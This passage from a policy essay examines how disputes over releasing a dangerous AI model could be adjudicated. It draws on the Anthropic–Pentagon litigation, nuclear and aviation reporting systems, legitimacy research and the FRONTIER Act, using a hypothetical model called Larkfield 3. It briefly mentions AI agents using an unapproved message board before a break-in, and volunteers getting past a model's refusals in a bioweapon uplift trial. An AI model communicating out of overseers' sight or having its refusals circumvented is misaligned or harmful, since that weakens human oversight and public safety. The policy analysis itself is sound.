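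Separate funding protects an agency from yearly bargaining, but not from a legislature determined to weaken it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of an annual vote. In 2025, Congress lowered the bureau's funding cap from 12% of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses to 6.5%.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A government can punish a developer by taking away its contracts and discouraging others from dealing with it. Two lawsuits concern whether the US government did this to Anthropic in 2026, and the courts have disagreed.

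American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Defense Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" or declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

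Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth ordered the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. As of September, no other American company had received the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

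The government held that commanders, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses its tools. A Pentagon spokesman quoted by WFMD, a radio station, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, argued in a four-page memo to justify the designation that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and an executive's questions about how the military had used Claude in one operation. Michael later said Anthropic had expected the department to call and ask permission whenever it needed an exception.

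Anthropic said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do for surveillance. It offered to help the department move to another supplier. It also gave evidence that it couldn't see, change or switch off Claude once the model was on military systems, so its two limits were only promises in a contract. It believed the government was punishing it for what it had said about AI safety.

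Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Federal trial court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Winner | Anthropic | The government, by two votes to one |
| Was it retaliation? | Yes | No |
| Effect | Cancelled one designation, the ban across government and the contractor boycott | Left the other designation in force |
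| Next step | The government's appeal is open | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin relied heavily on what officials had said and done at the time. Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security, then days later called Anthropic a danger to national security. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive that they were "very close" to a deal. By the end of the case, the government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, a claim based mainly on the company's criticism. Lin also ruled that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the penalties took effect. She accepted that the department could buy its AI from anyone it liked.

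Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief on the government's side, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The majority in Washington took a similar view. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas thought overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. He and Judge Neomi Rao had suggested at the May hearing that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust might be enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented.

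The military has a good reason to refuse a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but that doesn't explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for its payroll. The breadth of the original orders looks more like punishment than caution, and Lin's account of the motive is more convincing. She had unusually good evidence, though, because the president and the defence secretary had attacked Anthropic on social media. A more discreet official could impose the same penalties and leave a company with almost no evidence to show a judge.

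Neither case is over. Anthropic asked the full Washington court for a rehearing on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes other American companies to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

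For now, the two rulings leave Anthropic roughly where it was in April, when MeriTalk described the effect of earlier split decisions. Anthropic can't get defence contracts, and contractors can't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but they can use it in other work, and other agencies can use it too. Winning in one court has therefore only partly helped Anthropic. After Lin's first order in March, the Pentagon's technology chief said the ban stood despite it, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

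One of the laws that Hegseth used already required him to consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and notify Congress. But the government's records didn't describe any less intrusive measure it had considered. An AI law should also require the negotiator and the risk assessor to be different people, since Michael was both. If an agency wants to use Larkfield 3 without its safeguards, someone at another agency should rule on whether the model is safe.

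### Dissent at the nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives its staff two formal ways to disagree with a safety decision. Before managers sign a document, an employee can attach a "non-concurrence" that explains the objection. After they sign it, the employee can file a "differing professional opinion". A small panel of agency staff who weren't involved in the decision reviews the opinion, and the employee can suggest people for one of the seats. The panel advises a senior manager, who decides in writing. The employee can appeal to a higher official and can ask the agency to publish the file.

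Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the process in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner proved that the equipment could survive earthquakes on newly studied faults nearby. The panel disagreed, and he lost his appeal in 2014. The plant kept running, but Peck got a written answer from people who had not made the original decision, and Dahl currently has no right to such an answer.

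Staff file only a handful of these opinions each year, in an agency of roughly 3,000 people. They may settle most disagreements informally, or they may be afraid. A 2018 internal study of reprisal and its chilling effect suggests that fear is at least part of the reason. Some people who had raised differing views believed that doing so had harmed their careers, and their stories discouraged colleagues. In 2016, seven of the agency's engineers went around the process and used a procedure meant for the public to ask their own employer to fix an electrical weakness at nuclear plants.

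A developer or an AI regulator could copy the process, but someone from outside should sit on the panel, and the objection should go automatically to whoever rules on the model. If Larkfield had to send every non-concurrence along with its test results, Dahl wouldn't need to contact an outsider, and Larkfield would find it harder to call her disloyal.

### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Another airline's crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake at the same airport six weeks earlier. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

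The FAA then set up a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally won't impose a fine or suspension. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or pilots with a recent violation. NASA now receives about 100,000 reports in a typical year.

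Trust in these systems depends on who holds the reports. Airlines run similar programmes of their own, and those for pilots at Delta, Comair and American lapsed between 2006 and 2008 in disputes with the unions over discipline. The number of reports about a problem also doesn't show how common it is, because people choose what to send and nobody verifies most of it.

AI companies could use such a system for near misses. OpenAI's staff saw agents using an unapproved message board weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. A confidential report to a neutral body might have reached someone who recognised the danger, and other developers could have checked their own systems. But the system would do less for Dahl, because she would be accusing her employer, while pilots mostly report mistakes, often their own. To conceal her identity, NASA's staff would probably also have to remove the name of the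 model and the design of the trial, which an adjudicator would need.

### Anonymity and the right to answer

If Dahl stays anonymous, Larkfield can't point out that she lost an argument about the trial's design, or show that she wasn't in the room. But if she has to give her name, she may say nothing.

An adjudicator can often avoid the choice by treating her report as a lead rather than as evidence. Once the adjudicator has the server logs from the trial, Larkfield can dispute them without knowing who mentioned them. The adjudicator should ask for other records at the same time, because Larkfield could learn who talked from a request for only one file.

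This doesn't work if the only evidence is a conversation, such as an executive telling Dahl to keep the trial short. The adjudicator should then learn Dahl's name, question her in private and give Larkfield a summary it can answer. The European Court of Human Rights has long been wary of criminal convictions that rest mainly on anonymous witnesses, and similar caution would make sense here. Anonymous testimony might justify a short hold, but an adjudicator shouldn't fine Larkfield or name an executive unless the company has had a chance to challenge the witness.

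Larkfield should also see the factual findings before they become final. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured opportunity to correct errors in an audit without letting them influence its conclusions. A deadline of a few days and a public count of the corrections the adjudicator accepted would help keep Larkfield from using this step to influence the ruling.

Some reports will be false. A rival could invent one, and an employee who expects to lose her job might file one to make herself harder to fire. The cheapest defence is to check each report before acting on it. Suppose that comparing a report with the server logs costs $50,000, and that only one report in a hundred reveals a wrongful clearance. Checking all hundred would cost $5 million, far less than the $10 billion assumed earlier for that error. Imposing a month's hold after each of them would cost $5 billion.

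The law should protect anyone who had reasonable grounds for a report, even if the report turns out to be wrong. Only people who knew their report was false should lose that protection. If people could be fired for honest mistakes, only those who were certain would come forward, and hardly anyone is certain about a model like Larkfield 3. Motives shouldn't matter either. Dahl may enjoy proving her managers wrong, but that doesn't change which model version is in the logs. Larkfield could still fire her for selling its secrets to a competitor, if it could prove that was the reason.

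## Why would the losing side and the public accept a ruling?

Adjudicators would need less protection from retaliation if the losing side believed that adjudicators had a right to decide. A company that loses can obey the ruling and still lobby to abolish the panel, and an evaluator that loses can tell the press that the panel was a sham.

Political scientists use "legitimacy" both for people's belief that a body has the right to decide, which surveys can measure, and for a justified claim to that right, which needs an argument. People might respect a captured panel for years because they don't know it has been captured, or despise an honest one because it blocked a product they liked.

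A ruling can be legitimate in either sense and still be mistaken. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* gives the example of a "not guilty" verdict after a fair trial, which someone can accept as legitimate while thinking the jury got it wrong.

### Losing after a fair hearing

In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker used mock disputes to study what makes a procedure feel fair. *Aircraft Noise Distribution as a Fairness Dilemma* explains that they distinguished *process control* (a say in what the adjudicator hears) from *decision control* (a say in the ruling). People were often content to leave the ruling to someone else if they could present their own case. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* reports that participants cared about telling their side, in person or through an advocate.

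Thibaut and Walker thought people wanted process control because it would help them get a fair result. The psychologist Tom Tyler, who interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about the police and courts, argued that this was only part of the explanation. People also wanted officials to apply the rules consistently, treat them with respect and explain decisions, partly because they took this treatment as a sign of their standing in the community. Larkfield's executives might care less about their standing, but they would surely accept a six-month block more readily if a rival with the same test result had to wait too.

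*The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background* tested these ideas on 189 defendants in Dutch criminal cases. Defendants who felt fairly treated in court trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against the outcome. A rise of one standard deviation in perceived fairness went with a rise of 0.50 standard deviations in trust and a fall of 0.45 standard deviations in the inclination to protest. But a defendant who gets a light sentence may remember the judge as fair, and a survey like this can't show whether fair treatment or the light sentence explains the results.

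Researchers in Sweden avoided this problem by choosing the procedures themselves. In some of their 27 main experiments, they gave school classes an average of about $290 and had each class decide whether to donate it to charity or spend it on a party. They varied how the class made the decision, then asked the students how fair the procedure was and how willing they were to accept the result. Getting the preferred outcome had about twice as much effect on acceptance as the procedure did. People who disliked the outcome also tended to rate the same procedure as less fair.

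Letting people vote directly helped somewhat, but it rarely mattered whether experts or elected politicians decided. Replacing one official with five virologists might therefore do little to make Larkfield accept a block, and the main reason to do it would be accuracy. The Swedish researchers accept that fair procedures may still build trust in an institution over many years.

### Would people rather have experts, a jury or an algorithm?

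Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, asked 93 American Facebook users to judge decisions about whether a post should stay up, using nine real posts that divided opinion. Each participant saw four decisions, supposedly made by a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts (as on Meta's Oversight Board) and a jury of users. The researchers had chosen the outcomes at random, but told participants this only at the end. They calculated a legitimacy score, with a range of 20 points, from five questions, such as whether the decision-maker was trustworthy and should have this authority.

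The expert panel scored 1.68 points higher than the jury and 1.81 points higher than the algorithm, although the researchers had expected the jury to do best because it was democratic and independent of Facebook. The panel also scored about one point higher than the contractor, but that difference could have been due to chance. Half the participants thought the algorithm was the most impartial of the four, but only 30% called it the most trustworthy and 34% called it the least.

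Agreement with the decision mattered far more. Scores differed by about 7.4 points between the two ends of the agreement scale, and agreement alone explained 27% of the variation in scores. None of the four processes noticeably softened the reaction of people who disagreed.

Some of this probably applies to AI safety. People seem to like expertise even when they know little about the experts, and 42% of participants said in some form that groups could be more trustworthy or impartial than individuals. Independence may win a panel less public support than advocates of independence hope. Many participants noticed that the panel and the jury were more independent of Facebook, but few gave this as a reason for trusting them. An AI panel still needs independence, because a captured panel makes worse rulings even if the public doesn't object.

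But the participants were bystanders who could read the posts and decide for themselves. Most people can't judge a virology trial as they would a Facebook post or a football replay, so they might rely more on who made the decision, or just follow their political party. Larkfield would have a firm opinion and hundreds of millions of dollars at stake, so a better procedure would probably change its reaction even less.

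A new panel would also lack a reputation to draw on. Pan and colleagues mention the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the 2000 presidential election. Officials complied quickly and the court's standing suffered no measurable damage, which researchers attribute to the goodwill it had already built up. A close first case about the year's most popular model would therefore be risky for an AI panel.

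A panel can also try to win people over after it rules. *It's Not Over When It's Over?*, which reports two survey experiments about school closures in Sweden, suggests that people may see a decision as more legitimate when officials explain it, listen to them afterwards or reduce the harm it does. However, researchers who tested explanations for parliamentary decisions found no such benefit and some sign that explanations made people react more strongly to the outcome. Perhaps an explanation gives the losers something specific to attack. Larkfield still needs an explanation, because it can't appeal or improve its model without knowing why it lost.

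### What should losers be willing to accept?

Experiments show what people accept, which may differ from what they should accept. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin worked on what people should accept in health care, where somebody has to decide which treatments to fund and people disagree about who should go without. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* explains that theories of justice are too general to settle these disputes. The people who lose therefore need grounds for accepting the decision-maker's moral authority.

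Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, set four conditions:

- Publicity: the decision-maker makes the grounds for the decision fully public.
- Relevance: the decision rests on reasons that the people affected can agree are relevant.
- Revision: people can challenge the decision, and new evidence or arguments can change it.
- Enforcement: someone makes sure that the decision-maker meets the other three conditions.

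Larkfield's chief executive currently meets none of them. The chief executive can clear Larkfield 3 without publishing a reason, and Osier has nowhere to appeal.

Relevance easily rules out some reasons. Osier could accept harm to medical research as a reason against a delay, but not Larkfield's promise to its investors of an October launch. The argument that a foreign rival will release a similar model in two months anyway is harder to judge. Some fair-minded people would say this makes a block pointless, and others would say every developer will always have this excuse. *The ethical canary* reports critics' complaint that Daniels and Sabin leave "relevant" too vague, and adds that people also disagree about what makes a procedure fair. A legislature could reduce the problem by listing, before any dispute, the reasons an adjudicator may consider.

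### When the full reasons are dangerous

Publicity is the hardest condition to meet in a case about biological weapons. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, which applies the framework to a Ugandan hospital, takes a strict view of this condition, saying that "justice cannot abide secrets where people's well being is concerned". But a full account of why an adjudicator blocked Larkfield 3 could help anyone trying to build a weapon, because it might describe which laboratory steps the model explained best and how volunteers got past its refusals.

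One solution is for the adjudicator to publish its reasons with the dangerous parts removed. Without revealing any biology, it could disclose both trial results, how long the volunteers had, which version of the model they used, how it interpreted "substantial help" and how much danger it estimated. That would cover most of what Larkfield and Osier disagree about. Larkfield shouldn't choose the redactions, and the adjudicator should say in the published version whether the ruling depends on anything removed. Readers would still have to trust that the hidden part supports the conclusion.

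When some of the evidence is secret, advocates with security clearance can test it. Britain has used them since the late 1990s in some immigration cases. A "special advocate" sees the secret evidence and argues for the person it concerns, but after seeing it generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission. This is a serious handicap, because someone who doesn't know the allegation can't say they were in another city at the time. In 2009, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that detained terrorism suspects had to be told enough about the allegations to answer them.

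The handicap would matter less for Larkfield, which already knows much about its own model. The advocate would mostly represent Osier and the public, who can't see everything. A lawyer might miss a flaw that a virologist would spot, so each advocate would need help from a cleared scientist. The public would learn little directly, but an advocate who had argued for release and lost could still say publicly whether the hearing was fair.

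An adjudicator could instead publish everything later, which works well for many software flaws. Researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly, and the description does much less harm once users have installed the fix. But nobody can fix people's vulnerability to a virus in 90 days. The reasons for blocking Larkfield 3 might stay dangerous for decades. By then they would be useful only to historians, and Osier would have needed them much earlier to decide whether to appeal.

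For Larkfield 3, the best combination is to publish redacted reasons on the day of the ruling and to have a cleared advocate with a scientist at the hearing. In a case about cyberattacks, the full reasons could then be published on a fixed date, which would also give the adjudicator an incentive to be careful in the meantime.

### Whom does the public trust?

Most polls on this question come from organisations with an interest in the answer. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which published *AI Toplines* (2026), is an advocacy group that favours regulation. Fathom, which ran its own survey (2025), promotes licensed private verifiers. Verasight, a polling company, sponsored its own *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) and has less obvious reason to prefer one answer.

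| Poll | Subject of the question | Government | Companies | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June 2026 | Who should have the final say in AI safety disputes | 49% | 15% | Not an option |
| AIPI, June 2026 | Who should set safety standards and check that companies meet them | 62% | 24% | Not an option |
| Fathom, 2025 | Whom people trust to govern AI | 35% | 50% | 56% |

Each advocacy group found support for its own position, so the wording of their questions deserves scrutiny. AIPI asked people to choose between companies that evaluated themselves and a government that set "clear" standards, so its 62% may partly reflect dislike of the alternative. Fathom measured trust in each group separately, and someone can doubt the government's competence but still prefer it to a company judging its own product. In a 2026 CBS News poll, most Americans also doubted that the government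 would ensure people use AI appropriately.

Polls that ask about independent experts find relatively strong support for them. In an Anthropic survey, 43% of Americans trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI, while 15% trusted AI companies, according to Leodex's news report *Anthropic Survey*. Anthropic had no obvious reason to want that result. Verasight found that 89% wanted independent evaluators to review the most powerful systems before deployment, and 81% wanted the government to be able to block a risky one. Both answers are compatible with a system in which experts establish the facts and a public body makes the ruling.

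Some people will be hard to satisfy with any arrangement. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, one in five people trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. Others named sources they trusted, including university researchers and international bodies.

People also know little about particular cases. Verasight asked whether Anthropic or the US government was better placed to judge a model they were then fighting over. Of those asked, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, but 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the dispute to have an opinion. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans were almost equally willing to give the government the final say in general (53% and 52%). That agreement might not last if one party's leaders attacked a real ruling.

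### Can one country decide for everyone?

These polls surveyed only Americans, but people all over the world use the same models. American export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 led Anthropic to suspend both models for all customers at short notice in June 2026, according to the newsletter *The Sovereignty Wall & Vibe Coding's Reckoning* (2026). Customers in Brazil, for example, lost access because of a decision by American officials they can't vote out.

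The country where a developer is based can often enforce a ruling worldwide, because it has power over the company's staff, offices and bank accounts. Other countries can usually control only their own markets. The European Commission could order Larkfield 3 off the European market, but that wouldn't remove copies people had already downloaded elsewhere. A decision to clear a model also affects other countries. If American officials let Larkfield publish the model for download, they would expose people in every country to an attack, including countries that had decided to block it.

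Aviation shows how much the acceptance of a regulator's ruling abroad depends on trust in that regulator. Foreign regulators had long relied heavily on the FAA's judgement of American aircraft. After the second 737 MAX crash in March 2019, China and then the European Union grounded the plane while the FAA still considered it safe. The FAA grounded it three days after the crash. The FAA cleared the redesigned aircraft in November 2020, but Europe's regulator finished its own review before clearing it in January 2021, and Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with it until 2023.

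Governments could avoid some of this by sharing the fact-finding. A laboratory with staff from several countries could run one trial of Larkfield 3, and each government could then decide for itself how much risk is acceptable. Americans seem open to cooperation. In AIPI's poll, 55% supported working with other countries on shared safety standards and 26% opposed it, after reading arguments for both sides. Research by Gallup and the nonprofit Special Competitive Studies Project also found majority support for developing AI with other countries. But a shared laboratory wouldn't solve the problem of downloadable models, because the most permissive government would in effect decide for the rest. Countries would need to agree on a minimum standard before any of them allowed such a model to be released.

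### Satisfied losers and wrong rulings

Procedures that make people feel heard can also make them too trusting. In an experiment published in 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set students a target for how much work to do. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenters set the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Speaking afterwards couldn't change the target, but it still made the procedure seem fairer to students than not speaking at all.

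A government that had already decided to clear Larkfield 3 could use this effect. It could hold a long hearing with a courteous chair, thank Osier for its evidence and publish a thoughtful report. Osier might then think it had lost fairly. Larkfield and Osier could even both be satisfied with a ruling that endangered people who took no part in the hearing.

Acceptance can also leave errors uncorrected, because people who accept a wrong ruling don't appeal it. In the earlier example, appeals reduced 15 wrong rulings to five. If half of the people who appealed had instead accepted their loss because the hearing was pleasant, about ten errors would remain.

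A regulator shouldn't treat a low number of appeals or a high score in a satisfaction survey as evidence that its rulings are right. It should have a second panel recheck a random sample of the rulings that nobody appealed.

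## How do the bills before the US Congress divide the decision?

Federal law doesn't yet have a procedure for ruling on a model like Larkfield 3. The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the House in July 2026. It had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One of them was Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had worked with Obernolte on an earlier draft.

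In the Senate, John Thune, the majority leader, has been negotiating a separate bill with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not published a text by mid-September, when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described its main terms. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, set out a rival framework in August. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

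| Proposal | Who finds the facts | Who can stop a model | On what grounds | When a court gets involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A licensed verifier that the developer hires | The Commerce Secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | After a final order |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Still in dispute | The government | The model is unsafe | After a block, if the company challenges it |
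| ARI's framework | Government examiners | The government, in an emergency | An imminent threat that existing standards don't cover | Promptly after the government acts |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators, who need no licence | A court, at the government's request | An imminent catastrophic risk | Before any block |

### A verifier that the developer hires

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. All developers it covers must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. "Large" developers also need a safety framework and a yearly audit of whether they follow it. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire a government-licensed independent verification organisation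 (IVO).

The yearly auditor checks whether the company keeps its promises, while the IVO judges whether those promises are good enough. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors the bill, stresses this difference in *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*.

An IVO would have much better access than METR has at Anthropic. It could demand unredacted records, question staff and inspect systems, and a developer that refused could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. If Larkfield were a very large developer, its IVO could read the server logs from the two-hour trial and talk to Dahl.

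But Larkfield would choose the IVO. In Gujarat, auditors became far more honest when factories stopped choosing them. The bill bars the yearly auditors from taking fees that depend on the result, but it leaves the IVOs' conflict-of-interest rules to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

Two provisions work against this. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. The Under Secretary can also require a second assessment to check the first. Frequent second assessments would work much like Gujarat's repeat checks, but officials don't have to order any.

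The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits after a catastrophe. An injured person could win only by proving wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence, so a careless IVO would owe nothing. Without some protection, most firms might refuse the work, since a single attack could bankrupt them. A cap on damages would have dealt with that risk and still given IVOs a financial reason to be careful. Under the bill as written, Larkfield could choose a lenient IVO, and the victims of the IVO's carelessness would have a weaker claim than the women who sued TÜV Rheinland.

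The test that IVOs apply is also flawed, because a developer's safeguards are acceptable whenever the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose Larkfield 3 would bring $6 billion in benefits over its lifetime. On the earlier figures, releasing it now has an expected cost of $4 billion, so it would pass. But on the same figures, blocking it for six months would cost only $200 million, and waiting that long for better safeguards would prevent much of the harm. The IVO should compare releasing the model now with releasing it later, not with never releasing it.

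### Who can order a correction?

If an IVO finds a weakness, it recommends corrections. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. The developer sends the result to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the original report. The bill fines developers for failing to reply, but not for rejecting the advice.

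A court could order Larkfield to follow its own framework if the US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has signed up to receive reports, asked for an injunction. That would help if Larkfield broke a clear promise, but not if the IVO thought the promise itself was too weak, because only the Commerce Secretary can stop a model on safety grounds, and only when the risk is imminent. If a serious danger were still a year away, the IVO could criticize Larkfield in its report and Larkfield could reply, but the Secretary couldn't stop the model.

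In November 2026, Trahan proposed revising both the assignment of evaluators and the ordering of corrections. Each revision needs the other, because an official who could order corrections would still depend on the IVO's reports, and an IVO that Larkfield couldn't choose still couldn't make Larkfield act on them.

Some critics think the bill begins too late. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that auditors need real independence and records made at the time of a decision. The bill makes developers keep assessment reports and the supporting material for five years. A record of why Larkfield's managers settled on two hours would be more useful to an IVO than a justification they wrote after Dahl complained.

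### Forty-five days, then ninety

An IVO that thinks a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model, with or without a referral. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this by explaining in writing that there isn't time.

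A provisional order lasts 45 days at most. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and rule within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and has the burden of proving that "adequate evidence" supports it.

The bill also lets the Secretary conduct the hearing or appoint a hearing officer, and the Secretary makes the final ruling either way. So the official who accused Larkfield would judge whether the accusation was sound. A hearing could still correct an honest mistake, particularly if Larkfield produced evidence the Secretary hadn't seen, but it would offer little protection against a Secretary who wanted to punish the company.

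The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence". In federal contracting rules, the phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not". A low standard suits a short hold, since by the earlier calculation a hold is justified even when the probability of danger is very small. It is less suitable for a hearing that can lead to a much longer order.

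After the hearing, or after ten days if the developer hasn't asked for one, the Secretary can issue a final order for 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, each time on a new written finding. If the Secretary has published relevant testing methods, a technical assessment must accompany each finding. If the Secretary has published none, no assessment is required. This gives the Secretary a reason not to publish methods, when the Secretary should be explaining how the department measures danger.

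Apart from constitutional claims, a developer can challenge only a final order in court. The developer sues in the federal district court in Washington and can then appeal to the court above it. The district court must set a timetable within ten days, but has no deadline for a ruling. It can suspend or cancel the order only if the Secretary acted arbitrarily, abused their discretion or broke the law. Judges would therefore mostly defer to the Secretary on the science, but decide for themselves what "imminent" means. The bill's definition, "present or impending", leaves much open to interpretation.

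These rules allow a block that no judge ever examines. A Secretary could hold up Larkfield 3 for 45 days and then let the order lapse. Without a final order, Larkfield couldn't ask a court whether the evidence had been adequate. On the earlier figures, a one-month hold would cost $50 million, and this one would last one and a half times as long. The Secretary couldn't issue a second provisional order without materially different facts.

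The Secretary can also lose the chance to issue a final order by acting too slowly, because the order must be issued while the provisional one is still in force. If the developer asks for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to rule, five days remain to issue the final order. If the Secretary misses that deadline, the restrictions on the model end, however strong the evidence.

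### What if the Secretary does nothing?

The 72-hour deadline applies to the IVO, but the Secretary has no deadline for answering a referral and doesn't have to give reasons for refusing to act. Only the developer can ask for a hearing, and the bill provides no way for an evaluator, an employee, a state or the IVO itself to challenge a refusal.

General law wouldn't help them much. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should normally presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Osier would also struggle to show the personal injury that federal courts require.

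If the Secretary turned down a referral, it would be hard to notice. Congress hears about each emergency order within three days and gets a report twice a year, but the report doesn't have to cover referrals that were turned down. The public sees final orders but not provisional ones. State attorneys general who sign up would receive the IVO's referrals, so they could at least raise the alarm, or sue if the developer had broken its framework.

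The Secretary's role is the easiest part of the process to capture. The Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and must consult that official, but can ignore the advice. The president can dismiss the Secretary. A developer with friends in the White House would therefore need to influence only the Secretary, who would only have to leave a letter unanswered. Requiring a written answer within a few days, with a copy to Congress, would make this harder.

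The bill does more to restrain officials who want to block a model. No one in the federal government, including the president, could use another law to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office describes this as making the emergency power exclusive. But officials could still restrict a model by giving a different reason. The Defense Department said it acted against Anthropic because it distrusted the company as a supplier, so this rule probably wouldn't have prevented that action.

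### Larkfield 3 under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose the act is fully in force and Larkfield has hired an IVO called Fenwick. Osier sends Fenwick its trial result three weeks before the launch, and Fenwick takes a week to check the server logs.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Osier sends its result to Fenwick |
| 7 | Fenwick concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| 10 | Fenwick's deadline for referring the model to the Secretary |
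| 14 | Fenwick's deadline for sending a supplementary report to Larkfield and the Under Secretary |
| 20 | The Secretary serves a provisional order |
| 21 | Larkfield had planned to launch |
| 30 | Larkfield's deadline for requesting a hearing |
| 60 | The Secretary's deadline for ruling, if Larkfield made its request on day 30 |
| 65 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |

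A final order on day 60 would last until day 150, and one renewal would extend it to day 240. Larkfield should have its safeguards ready around day 180. It could then ask the Secretary to lift the order and would get an answer within 14 days. If Larkfield sued on day 60, the case would have a timetable by day 70, but the safeguards might well be ready before the court ruled.

Fenwick and the Secretary both acted quickly in this version, but the bill sets no deadline for Fenwick to reach a conclusion after it hears from Osier, and Fenwick has a commercial reason to take its time. Osier can't bypass Fenwick by filing an incident report, because the definition of an incident covers events such as a stolen model or a loss of control, not worrying test results. Osier could write to the Secretary, but the Secretary could ignore the letter.

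If the Secretary had not acted, Larkfield would have launched on day 21. The ordinary procedure for corrections would have been too slow. Larkfield received the report on day 14 and would have had until day 21 to answer it, Fenwick would have had another week to comment, and the Under Secretary might not have seen the exchange until day 35.

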